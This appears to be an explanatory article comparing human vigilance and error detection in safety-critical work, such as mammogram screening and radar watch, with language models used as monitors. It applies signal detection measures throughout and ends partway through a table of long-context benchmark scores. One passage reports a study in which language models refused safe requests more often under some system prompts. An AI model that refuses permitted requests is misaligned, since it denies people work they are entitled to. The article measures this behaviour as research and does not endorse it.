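# How AI Systems and People Compare at Keeping Watch and Catching Errors in Safety-Critical Work

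## What do vigilance and error detection mean, and how are they measured?

In some safety-critical jobs, people mostly check things that turn out to be in order. In breast cancer screening, for example, specialists examine X-ray images of the breast (mammograms) from women who have no symptoms. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, followed 360 specialists in England as they examined the mammograms of 1,069,566 women. Screening found cancer in 8,761 of the women (0.82%). Another 2,046 were diagnosed with cancer within three years after developing symptoms, though some of those tumours may not have been visible at screening. The specialists spent a median of 36 seconds on each woman's mammograms and sometimes examined those of 200 women without a break. The protocol of the trial behind these data, *Changing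 case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, describes the work as "highly skilled, pressurised and repetitive".

Radar operators, pilots, baggage screeners and power station staff all have to keep watch and catch errors, and they do so imperfectly. The question is whether AI systems, especially the language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do this at least as well as people.

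Vigilance means staying ready to notice rare or unpredictable signals over a long period. A target is whatever the watcher is meant to report, such as a tumour, a submarine or a wrong dose. Psychologists have studied vigilance in the laboratory since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth found that people on a simulated radar watch noticed a smaller share of targets as the session went on. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. They plot it against time on task, which is how long someone has worked without a break, measured in minutes or cases handled. Error detection is a broader term that also covers noticing that something is wrong in material that takes only a minute to read.

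### Four different tasks

Discussions of "monitoring" often run together four tasks that make different demands.

Some vigilance tasks involve waiting for a rare event. A radar operator may watch a screen for an hour before a target appears. The operator does not choose when that happens, and the target soon vanishes, so anyone looking elsewhere misses it. Mammogram readers search many separate cases, and each image stays on the screen until the reader has decided. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think this difference may be the most important reason why findings from radar do not carry over to screening. According to the historical review *The vigilance decrement* (2025), the British psychologist Donald Broadbent had already concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline over a watch when targets remain in view.

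Proofreading a long record is a third task. A pharmacist who checks a patient's file may find a dose on one page that is wrong only because of a kidney test many pages earlier. The hard part is connecting two distant passages in a file that nobody has divided into separate items. Without a fixed number of harmless items, there is also no obvious total to divide false alarms by, so researchers often count false alerts per document.

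The last skill is keeping track of details that change, which computer scientists call state tracking. An air traffic controller has to know which altitude each aircraft is currently cleared for. Each new instruction replaces an old one, so an entry that was correct can be dangerous five minutes later.

Real jobs combine these tasks. An anaesthetist watches for a sudden drop in blood pressure while keeping count of the drugs already given. But tests usually isolate one task, and a good score on one is weak evidence of ability on the others. A system that finds a planted mistake in a 300-page file has shown that it can proofread, but it may still be useless at watching for a sudden change.

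### Separating ability from readiness to report

When a watcher decides "target" or "no target" for each item, each decision has one of four outcomes. Reporting a real target is a hit, and overlooking one is a miss. Reporting a harmless item is a false alarm, and passing it over is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of real targets that the watcher reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the watcher reports. Doctors call the hit rate "sensitivity" and usually quote "specificity", which is 100% minus the false-alarm rate, instead of the false-alarm rate itself. Psychologists use "sensitivity" to mean discriminability, which is defined below.

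The hit rate is not enough by itself, because a watcher who reports everything scores 100%. Signal detection theory, which psychologists adopted from radar engineering in the 1950s, deals with this problem. As Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, every item gives the watcher some amount of evidence, such as how suspicious a shadow looks. Targets give more evidence than harmless items on average, but both vary, and the two ranges overlap. The watcher reports an item when its evidence passes a threshold, called the criterion. In the paper's example, the evidence averages 0 for harmless items and 2 for targets, each with a standard deviation of 1. A watcher who reports everything above 0.5 catches 93% of the targets but also reports 31% of the harmless items, which are false alarms. Raising the threshold lowers both rates, so a watcher can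 get more hits and fewer false alarms only if the two ranges overlap less.

Two formulas recover these quantities from the observed rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Discriminability, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. When d′ is 0, the watcher cannot tell targets from harmless items. The criterion, c, is the distance of the threshold from the neutral point midway between the averages. It is positive when the watcher is reluctant to report and negative when the watcher reports readily. In the illustration, d′ is 2 and c is −0.5.

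Suppose a watcher starts a shift with 80% hits and 10% false alarms, and ends it with 66% hits and 4.5% false alarms. Over the shift, d′ hardly changes, from 2.12 to 2.11, so the watcher can still tell targets from harmless items about as well. But c rises from 0.22 to 0.64, which means the watcher now needs more evidence before reporting a target. A supervisor who looked only at the hits would wrongly conclude that the watcher had become worse at distinguishing targets from harmless items.

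Something close to this happens in practice. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) analysed 2.9 million readings of mammograms by 148 radiologists in Norway in *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*. Between the 10th case in a batch and the 300th, the estimated hit rate fell from 88.6% to 82.4% and the false-alarm rate from 5.2% to 3.2%. Putting those rates into the formulas gives the last two rows below.

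| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example, early | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Worked example, late | 66% | 4.5% | 2.11 | 0.64 |
| Norway, 10th case | 88.6% | 5.2% | 2.83 | 0.21 |
| Norway, 300th case | 82.4% | 3.2% | 2.78 | 0.46 |

Most of the change is again in the criterion. The Norwegian hit rates are somewhat too high because the data leave out cancers that both readers of a mammogram missed. The pattern was different among the English specialists, who raised fewer false alarms over 200 women but showed no measurable fall in hits.

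Factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. Stanislaw and Todorov note that this is usually because the inspectors' criterion for calling an item faulty has changed. Remedies for a changed criterion would fail if the inspectors had instead become less able to see the faults.

Both measures can mislead. The formula for d′ assumes that the evidence from targets and from harmless items follows two normal curves of equal width, and researchers cannot test this assumption from yes-or-no answers alone. If a watcher who already makes almost no false alarms becomes more reluctant to report targets, only the hit rate can fall noticeably, so d′ may drop even though the watcher's ability has not. *The vigilance decrement* describes an unresolved dispute over how many laboratory findings this explains.

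Lapses of attention also complicate these measures. If the watcher with 80% hits and 10% false alarms looks away for a fifth of the time, hits drop to 64% and false alarms to 8%, which gives a d′ of 1.76 and a c of 0.52. By these measures, the watcher has become less able to detect signals and more reluctant to report them, although neither is true while they are looking.

### How many alerts are real

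Prevalence, the share of items that are targets, does not appear in either formula, but it largely determines whether a monitor is useful. If 50 of 10,000 items are targets, a watcher with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate would catch 45 targets and raise about 500 false alarms.

| | Reported | Not reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Harmless items | about 498 | about 9,452 | 9,950 |
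| All items | about 543 | about 9,457 | 10,000 |

Only 45 of about 543 alerts are real, or about one in twelve. False alarms outnumber real alerts because 5% of a very large group is far more than 90% of a very small one. A perfect hit rate would raise the proportion of real alerts only to one in eleven, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to nearly one in three.

These figures are realistic. In the Norwegian data, about 0.5% of readings involved a cancer that at least one reader had flagged. The radiologists made 12,464 correct flags and 128,418 false ones, so about one in eleven was right. Norwegian screening can tolerate this many false flags because a flag first leads to a discussion between colleagues, and only some of the women come back for further tests. It is harder for a control room to tolerate eleven false alarms out of twelve.

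Many experiments use test sets in which targets are common, because testing with rare targets requires enormous samples. If half of the 10,000 items were targets, the same watcher, with the same hit and false-alarm rates, would produce 4,500 hits and 250 false alarms, and 95% of the alerts would be real. Human watchers also tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the prevalence effect).

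### Language models as watchers

A language model is an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes one token at a time, each depending on everything before it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines the context window in its documentation (*Context windows*) as all the text a model can refer to when it produces a response, including the response itself. Anthropic compares the window to working memory, as distinct from what the model learned in training, and gives its maximum size as one million tokens. An agent is a language model that acts in repeated steps through software tools. For example, it might run a search, read the result, open a file and then send a message.

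Hits, false alarms, d′ and c apply to AI systems without modification, and researchers have begun to use them this way. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of whether models use a software tool when it is needed and not otherwise. Two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had almost the same accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. The gemma model rarely used the tool, even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini used it most of the time, often unnecessarily. If they behaved this way as monitors, the gemma model would miss many problems and Phi-3.5-mini would raise many false alarms, but their accuracy scores would not show the difference.

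A model's criterion also depends on how its operators phrase their instructions. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models a mixture of safe and unsafe requests under different standing instructions. They counted refusal of an unsafe request as a hit and refusal of a safe one as a false alarm. Instructions that stressed refusing produced an average c of 0.30, against 0.55 for instructions that stressed answering, and the shift was in the same direction in all 13 models. The kind of instruction explained about 29% of the variation in c not explained by other factors, but only 8% of the variation in d′. Refusing requests is quite different from watching a control panel, and the three most advanced models, GPT-6 Astra among them, were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each. Still, the result is a reason to distrust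 any claim that a model "catches more" than people do when the false-alarm rate is missing, because a different instruction might have produced the extra hits along with extra false alarms.

d′ assumes that the two curves are equally wide, but *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) reports that every model it examined violated this assumption, some badly, with one curve nearly twice as wide as the other. For these models, d′ will change slightly even when only the criterion has moved. A safer method is to vary the threshold and plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at each setting. The area under the resulting curve runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination.

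### What corresponds to time on task

Time on task is simple to define for a person, but a language model has no exact equivalent. Its internal settings do not change as people use it, and each new call starts from whatever text the software supplies. If a hospital sends 1,000 reports to a model in 1,000 separate calls, fatigue will not make the model less accurate by the last report. But if the model cannot recognise a certain kind of error, it will miss that error wherever it appears, from the first report to the last.

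An AI system's performance can also vary with the time of day and the day of the week. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave the same physics problem to a fixed version of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, ten times every three hours for nearly three months. They found no upward or downward trend, but they did find daily and weekly cycles, which accounted for about 20% of the variation in the averaged scores and shifted them by up to 14% of the full scale. They suggest that providers may reduce computation when demand is high. The evidence is limited to one problem and one model, but any such cycle would affect a monitor that runs day and night.

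For AI systems, the closest counterparts to time on task are the length of the input, the number of steps and the hours of running. Length matters when material builds up in one context window instead of arriving in fresh calls, and Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall decline as the number of tokens grows. Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, use the word "fatigue" for a deterioration they measured in nine fairly small models while each wrote a long text. Its signs include falling attention to the original instructions and a drift into repetition. They track it token by token, so an hour's pause would make no difference, whereas a rest can restore a human watcher.

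The number of steps matters for agents because the result of each action, including any mistake, is added to the context for the next one. Over hours of running, performance also depends on the software around the model. That software has to keep calling the model, which monitors nothing between calls. When the context window fills up, the software must also drop or condense older material, possibly including details that matter later. Anyone comparing a radiologist at the 200th case with a model at the 200th case must therefore first specify whether the model received the cases in one long context or in 200 separate calls.

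## How well do people keep watch over long periods?

### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British aircrews flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching radar screens for the blips of German submarines. The observers had extensive training and every reason to try hard, yet they missed more blips as a flight went on. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite a 1944 report in which the decline began after about 30 minutes for operators looking for submarines and 45 minutes for those looking for aircraft. The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

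In Mackworth's Clock Test, observers spent two hours watching a pointer move around a dial in small, regular steps. Occasionally, at irregular intervals, it jumped two steps instead of one, and they had to report the double jump. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Research Council book on military crews, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more gradually after that. In later experiments with many other tasks, at least half of the loss occurred in the first 15 minutes. Mackworth recommended that nobody do such work for more than 30 minutes at a time.

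People often perform poorly even at the start of a watch, before their performance declines. *The vigilance decrement* presents results from three early laboratories, where observers detected about 67% to 85% of targets at the beginning. By the end, two of the three groups detected only slightly more than half.

Mackworth also found that a half-hour break, a telephone call, or telling observers how well they were doing reduced or eliminated the decline. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. In 1958 another psychologist, H. M. Jenkins, greatly reduced the decline with 30-second interruptions every five minutes, which would be too short to relieve ordinary tiredness.

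Like people, jumping spiders detect fewer targets as a session goes on, and caffeine makes the drop smaller. Dolphins, which can sleep with one half of the brain at a time, kept responding to target tones for at least 120 hours.

### Ability, caution or lapses

Observers who report fewer targets may have become less able to tell them from harmless events (a lower d′) or less willing to report doubtful ones (a stricter criterion). They may also have had brief lapses of attention. Psychologists have argued over these explanations since 1963, when Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found a stricter criterion and Jane Mackworth and a colleague found a fall in d′. By 1977 John Swets, who helped develop signal detection theory, had reviewed dozens of experiments and found that the criterion nearly always became stricter, while in many of them d′ did not change.

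Raja Parasuraman tried to work out which tasks reduce d′. In some tasks, everything the watcher needs is present at once, as when a listener decides whether a burst of noise contains a tone. In others, the watcher has to compare each event with a remembered standard, as when deciding whether a tone is slightly louder than usual. In a 1979 experiment, Parasuraman tested both kinds of listening task for 45 minutes, with either 15 or 30 sounds a minute. Hits and false alarms fell over time in all four conditions, which suggests that listeners became more cautious. But d′ fell only when listeners had to remember the standard and heard 30 sounds a minute.

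*The vigilance decrement* suggests that the reason may be repetition rather than memory load, because hearing nearly identical tones over and over dulls the response to them. In 1995 Judi See and colleagues combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found some loss of d′ in the great majority, including many that Parasuraman's scheme would have excluded.

Thomson and colleagues replied in 2016 that such losses may be artefacts of the very low false-alarm rates in short, easy laboratory tasks. They asked volunteers to watch for words that named four-legged animals. For one group, they included the names of other animals, which tempted people into false alarms. When the researchers calculated d′ from all the words, it appeared to fall. When they used only the animal names, d′ did not change, but the criterion became stricter. Critics objected that Thomson and colleagues had ignored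 much of the earlier research, and *The vigilance decrement* agrees with the critics.

A yes-or-no test yields only a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, which are too few numbers to separate three possible causes of worsening performance. McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, plotted the share of "yes" answers against signal strength, which gives an S-shaped curve. If watchers become more cautious about answering "yes", the whole curve moves towards stronger signals. If they become less able to tell signals from non-signals, it becomes less steep. If their attention lapses, they sometimes miss even the most obvious signals, so the curve levels off below 100%. The curves of 99 young adults changed in all three ways between the first and last parts of a visual task. However, when other researchers applied the method to a large earlier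 experiment, they found that lapses explained the apparent loss of ability.

The decline can also be very small. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley analysed data from 180 people who acted as cybersecurity officers for 12 minutes. Every 1.5 seconds they saw four three-digit numbers and had to judge whether the four together indicated normal or malicious activity. The numbers averaged 490 for normal activity and 510 for malicious activity, but varied too much for any single number to show which it was. Between the first and last four minutes, the hit rate fell by about one percentage point and the false alarm rate by slightly less, and neither change was clearly different from zero.

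According to the researchers' model, attention lapsed on about 5% of screens at the start and 7% at the end, while people's estimates of the average became slightly more accurate when they were attending. The criterion did not change, perhaps because the instructions gave 500 as the dividing line and a number is easy to remember. But one screen in five showed malicious activity, a high rate for a vigilance task. Gyles and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier experiment on pairs of digits, in which no more than 2% of the items were targets and the hit rate fell by roughly 35 percentage points from one six-minute block to the next.

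Growing caution therefore has the strongest support as a general cause, and the newer methods also give good support for lapses. A real loss of ability seems possible but limited to certain tasks.

### Theories of the decline

Resource-depletion theory treats attention as a supply that continuous work uses up. This agrees with how people feel. In one 40-minute experiment, participants' fatigue ratings rose by 120%. But Sharpe and Tyndall (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, point out that the theory does not fully explain why performance falls so soon or why a brief break restores it. The theory also does not predict that people's estimates will become more accurate as a watch goes on, as they did in the cybersecurity task.

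According to mindlessness theory, performance declines because monotonous work becomes automatic and the mind drifts away from it. The theory describes "zoning out" well, but Sharpe and Tyndall note that performance also declines in complex, engaging tasks that people cannot do automatically. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment that fits the theory even less well. Once several hundred practice trials had made detection automatic, people's performance stayed stable throughout the watch, and it declined only in tasks that still required deliberate effort.

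According to a third account, resource-control theory, people's supply of attention stays constant but they gradually lose control over where it goes, so more of it goes to their own thoughts. This fits the rise in lapses better. Sharpe and Tyndall think it still cannot explain why lapses are inevitable. They argue that perfect vigilance is impossible because brain activity naturally fluctuates, and they cite studies in which trained lifeguards became significantly worse at noticing drowning swimmers within ten minutes, regardless of experience. Their argument gives good reason to expect some lapses from everyone, but it does not give the rate, which a safety engineer needs to know.

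These theories are mainly about attention, but people who are still paying attention can also become more cautious about reporting targets. Angus Craig suggested in the 1970s that people begin a watch expecting too many targets, then report fewer as they learn how rare targets are. His analysis of 30 published studies strongly supported this. If he is right, part of the decline is a sensible adjustment to experience, although it still causes people to miss targets.

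### Watches in real work

Nearly all of this evidence comes from volunteers who knew that they were in an experiment and that missing a target would harm no one. Workplaces have still based rules on it. Guidance for English cervical screening laboratories called for breaks every 10 to 15 minutes, and European airport rules limit continuous viewing of baggage images to 20 to 30 minutes. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found only four earlier studies of people doing their actual jobs, compared with 608 publications on the vigilance decrement in the Medline database.

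Two of the four studies were about radar. The 1944 report found a decline but gave few details of its methods and did not state the number of operators. In a later study, researchers mixed simulated targets into live air traffic data and found no decline among 16 operators.

The third study took place at an international airport, where researchers added simulated threats to X-ray images of baggage, as airports do routinely. One group of screeners worked for the usual 20 minutes, while the other could work for up to an hour and choose when to take breaks. Both groups detected the same share of threats. The study included only 22 screeners, so it could easily have missed a modest difference. Detection did decline over time when the workload was high.

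The fourth study was the Norwegian analysis of mammogram readings. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues then added their own study, using a year of screening at 46 English centres. The 360 specialists recommended recalling 4.66% of women for further tests at the start of a session, but only 3.24% by the 200th woman since their last break of 20 minutes or more. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the difference would amount to 28,400 unnecessary recalls. Their average time per woman fell from 73.7 to 55.1 seconds over the 200 cases. The share of women in whom they detected cancer did not change significantly, although 200 cases took most of them more than two hours.

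For about half of the women, the software gave the two specialists the same batch in opposite orders, and both recalled fewer women towards the end of their own session. This suggests that the drop did not arise because women late in a session were less likely to need further tests. The pattern also held within sessions of similar length, so it did not arise because faster and less cautious specialists chose to work longer.

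The trial was originally designed to test the effect of reversing the order. In normal practice both specialists read a batch in the same order, so if both became less vigilant towards the end, they would tend to miss cancers in the same women. Reading in opposite orders should then have increased the number of cancers found, but it did not. This is good evidence against a serious decline in vigilance within a single batch, although the median batch contained only 35 women.

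The evidence for longer sessions is less conclusive. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues estimate that the odds of detecting a cancer change by a factor of 0.998 with every five additional women (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 women, the odds would fall by about 8%, with a range from about 21% lower to 3% higher. The data rule out a collapse in detection but are consistent with a modest fall.

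Backmann and colleagues found a modest fall in Norway, among 610,104 women. The table compares the two countries. The Norwegian figures count readings in which a radiologist marked a mammogram as suspicious, and start at the tenth case.

| Women examined since the last break | England: recommended for tests | England: average time | Norway: false flags | Norway: correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
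| Start (Norway: 10th) | 4.66% | 73.7 s | 5.4% | 4.0 per 1,000 |
| 100th | 3.69% | 60.6 s | 4.6% | 3.8 per 1,000 |
| 200th | 3.24% | 55.1 s | 3.9% | 3.6 per 1,000 |

Correct flags in Norway fell by 10% between the 10th and the 200th case, and the English data are consistent with a fall of that size. False flags fell by more than a quarter. Radiologists in both studies may therefore have grown more cautious in the same way, though a resulting rise in missed cancers was measurable only in Norway. Norwegian radiologists also sped up as they went on, taking a median of 35 seconds on the 10th case and 23 seconds on the 150th. Backmann and colleagues estimate that shorter reading times account for 17% of the fall in correct flags.

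The Norwegian decline may not be due only to time on task. Staff sometimes told radiologists about suspicious cases, which then went to the front of the queue. The first three cases after a break produced 7.2 correct flags per 1,000, compared with 3.8 for cases after the 66th. Backmann and colleagues left the first three out of their main analysis, but if the sorting extended past the third case, fewer obvious cancers would have remained for later in the session.

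### Choosing the pace and the breaks

Mackworth's observers could not slow the pointer or look at a jump again, whereas a mammogram specialist whose attention wanders for ten seconds can look at the image again and just takes longer. The airport study supports this explanation, since the decline appeared only when bags arrived quickly. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues add that medical specialists may be more motivated than laboratory volunteers.

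Specialists can also decide when to rest. In the laboratory, breaks usually reduce the decline whether people choose them or not, and the baggage screeners reported being more engaged when they could choose when to stop. Because specialists could stop when they felt their concentration failing, the long sessions in the English data probably include few in which someone kept working while exhausted. The English result therefore isn't evidence of how people would perform if they had to continue.

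Specialists reading mammograms recall more women just after a break. After at least eight hours away, they started by recalling about 5% of women. After breaks of 20 minutes or more they started at 4.7%, even if they had ended the previous session near 3%. Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues (2012) had already reported a similar effect in *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms*, where seven specialists at one centre recalled more women in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten. Frequent compulsory breaks would probably produce more false alarms without finding more cancers. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting specialists work without interruption for as long as they choose, but warn against assuming the same applies to other jobs.

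Backmann and colleagues excluded readings between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m., so their results may not apply to the many control rooms that need someone on watch all night. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes a simulated radar task in which people detected every target after 6 hours awake but only 70% after 66 hours. Lost sleep has the greatest effect in the early morning.

### When targets are rare

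The prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, can appear even at the start of a watch. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 and 2007 by varying how often target objects appeared in images that volunteers searched, including simulated baggage X-rays. In 2013 they found the same tendency in newly trained airport screeners. It may help explain why American airport staff failed to detect more than 70% of mock weapons and explosives in an undercover test, although such a test cannot establish the cause.

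The usual explanation is that people who rarely find a target demand more evidence before reporting one and give up each search sooner, though their d′ need not change. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the same thing happens as readers see one normal mammogram after another during a session. This would explain why they read faster and recall fewer cases, without any loss of ability. It also fits Craig's idea that watchers gradually learn how rare targets are.

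Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, examined whether pooling several people's judgments solves the problem. They first reanalysed experiments in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. The students knew in advance what proportion was cancerous. When it was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. When cancerous cells were more common, the students missed a smaller share of them and raised more false alarms.

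Taking the majority verdict of seven students reduced errors in most conditions, but it increased the misses when only 10% of cells were cancerous. The reason is arithmetical. If each of three people independently has a probability p of recognising a target, the probability that at least two of them do so is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three people each independently recognise 80% of targets, a majority vote recognises 90%. If they each recognise 40%, the vote recognises only 35%. Voting makes the more common response even more common, so it increases misses when targets are rare enough that most people overlook them.

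A different rule for combining judgments can avoid this. In Norwegian breast screening, one radiologist's flag is enough to start a discussion, so a cancer is missed only if both radiologists overlook it. Two people who each miss 51% of targets would together miss about 26% if their errors were independent. The actual figure is likely to be higher, because both have learned to expect few targets and some images will look harmless to both.

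Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the images that needed labels. Users also labelled practice images, mixed in with the others, and learned the right answer after each one. When 20% of the practice images were also cancerous, individual users missed 35–40% of the cancerous cells in the images that needed labels. Pooling nine yes-or-no answers reduced this to 28%. Increasing the share of cancerous practice images to 50% made individual users miss fewer cancerous cells but give more false alarms, even though the images that needed labels were no different.

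The researchers achieved a larger improvement by asking users for probabilities and correcting these afterwards. They used the practice images, whose answers they knew, to measure how far the probabilities were from the truth. They then adjusted each probability p to a new value f with the formula

ln[f / (1 − f)] = α ln[p / (1 − p)] + β

where α and β are numbers that they fitted to the practice results. If α and β were both 1, for example, an estimate of 40% would become 64%, and the cell would count as cancerous instead of healthy.

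Correcting each user's answers separately raised individuals' miss rate to nearly 60%, probably because each person had seen too few practice images for a reliable correction. But when the researchers also corrected the pooled probabilities, the group missed only about 9% of cancerous cells and had a false alarm rate of about 3%. The users' answers already contained much of the information needed to recognise the cancerous cells, but the threshold for calling a cell cancerous had been too high.

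The same correction might recover less in breast screening, because these users had unlimited time for each image and the prevalence was 20%, compared with roughly 1% in screening. People can also pass the bias on to machines. Epping and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on the pooled yes-or-no labels from users whose practice images were 20% cancerous. The networks missed 24% of the cancerous cells in new images, nearly as many as the 28% missed in the labels.

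## Do language models miss more as the text gets longer?

A long text is the closest equivalent, for a language model, to a long watch for a person. Several current models accept a million tokens at once, which the software developer Simon Willison estimates is about 700,000 words, or seven novels. A hospital could paste in a patient's entire file, or a power station months of log entries. Models in 2025 were clearly less reliable on longer inputs. By September 2026, the best scores on the most widely quoted test barely fell as the text got longer, but that test is easier than monitoring.

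### How a model looks up a detail

Suppose a nurse asks a model which antibiotic a patient received on Tuesday, and one sentence in the file contains the answer. Almost all language models are transformers, a type of neural network that looks up such facts using a calculation called attention. The network turns every token into a long list of numbers. From each list it computes three others: a key, which encodes what the token could be useful for; a value, which holds the information to pass on; and a query, which encodes what kind of information would help at that point in the text.

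To answer the nurse, the network compares the query at the end of the question with the key of every earlier token. The better the match, the higher the token's score, s. The network then turns the scores into weights:

weight of token i = e^(sᵢ) / [e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ)]

Finally, it multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results. If "amoxicillin" has nearly all the weight, the model will very probably write it.

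Because the weights always add up to 1, more attention for one token means less for the others, as Nikolay Savinov of Google DeepMind points out in The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beats OpenAI's o3 model*. In an invented example, the right token scores 10 and every irrelevant token scores 0. If the file uses different words from the question (it mentions black, tarry stools, say, when the question is about bleeding), the right token scores only 8. If the file also contains seven similar entries from other days, each of those scores 9.

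| Weight on the right token | 1,000 irrelevant tokens | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same words as the question | 96% | 18% | 2% |
| Different words | 75% | 3% | 0.3% |
| Same words, plus seven similar entries | 28% | 12% | 2% |

Length alone reduces the right answer's share of the weight, and a paraphrase makes the decline start at a shorter length. Similar entries reduce that share even in a short text, where the seven wrong days together get more than twice the weight of the right one.

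Real models are less fragile than this because they run the calculation many times in parallel in each layer, and training can widen the gap between good and bad matches. To keep the weight at 96% while the text grows from 1,000 tokens to a million, the score only has to rise from 10 to about 17. Length therefore makes lookup harder without setting a fixed limit. Marwah and colleagues found that small models' attention to the original prompt stayed close to zero when the input was 1,446 tokens long, but was much higher when it was 192. The leading models now cope with inputs nearly 700 times longer than 1,446 tokens.

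### Finding a single fact

The simplest test, "needle in a haystack", hides one sentence in a long, unrelated text and asks a question that only this sentence answers. Models did poorly on it at first. In 2023 Anthropic's Claude 2.1 scored 27% on one version, but according to Willison the score rose to 98% when Anthropic began the model's answer with a phrase announcing the most relevant sentence. The text and question were the same, so most of the original failures probably came from a tendency not to answer rather than an inability to find the sentence. In signal detection terms, the phrase seems to have shifted the model's criterion for answering.

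Language models now have little trouble finding a single fact in a long text. CodingFleet, a website that compares models, reports accuracy of 99% for Gemini 3 and 96% for GPT-5.5 with a million tokens of text.

*Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) examined how far such success depends on an easy match between question and answer. The three work at Chroma, a company that builds search tools for AI applications and so has a commercial interest in showing that long inputs work badly, but their design was careful. They kept the question and the hidden sentence fixed and varied only the amount of text around them, whereas many tests also make the task harder as the text gets longer. They tested 18 models at eight lengths, with the sentence in 11 positions.

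Each question had eight versions of the hidden sentence, some worded much like the question and others only loosely related to it. Accuracy fell as the text grew, and it fell faster for the loosely related versions. The better models could answer from those versions in short texts, so the wording alone did not cause their failures in longer ones.

The researchers then added distractors. One question asked for the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate. The distractors gave advice from a professor, the worst advice from a classmate, advice from a high school classmate, and advice the narrator no longer believed in. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop grew as the text got longer. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 tended to reply that they could find no answer, which in monitoring work would leave more targets unreported.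 OpenAI's GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer, which would send staff to the wrong page.

Unexpectedly, all 18 models did better when the researchers shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text, although a stray sentence should stand out more in a coherent essay. Hong and colleagues have no explanation for this, and the simple account of attention given above does not predict it either.

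The models also answered 306 questions about long chat histories. The full histories averaged about 113,000 tokens, but only about 300 of those tokens were relevant. Every model did better when it received only the relevant part. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history did not contain the dates of a gardening workshop and a tomato planting, although it contained both. Letting models reason before answering raised their scores on both versions, but they still scored lower on the full histories.

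The decline was not always smooth either, so a good result at one length was weak evidence about the next. The Decoder describes a 2025 test of understanding long stories in which OpenAI's o3 made no mistakes up to 8,000 tokens, dipped at 16,000 and 60,000, and failed badly at 192,000, where Gemini 2.5 Pro still scored over 90%.

### Telling near-identical passages apart

Real files are full of distractors. For example, a patient may have had eight blood counts that differ only in their dates and a few digits. The multi-round co-reference resolution (MRCR) test imitates this difficulty. According to LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR*, the model receives a long artificial conversation in which a user repeats a request, and it has to retrieve the response to one particular instance of that request. In the version with eight instances, it might have to reproduce the sixth of eight short poems about rain.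 A random pick would be correct one time in eight.

Models that could find a single fact did badly on this at first. According to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5% at a million tokens, and GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, scored 36.6% on texts of 512,000 to a million tokens. Aigazine, a news site, reports about 18.5% for an earlier Claude model. These figures are second-hand. The more recent ones in the table were published by the developers, in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3*.

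| Model | 256,000–512,000 tokens | 512,000–1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 66.3% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 98.5% | 98.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 100.0% | 96.3% |

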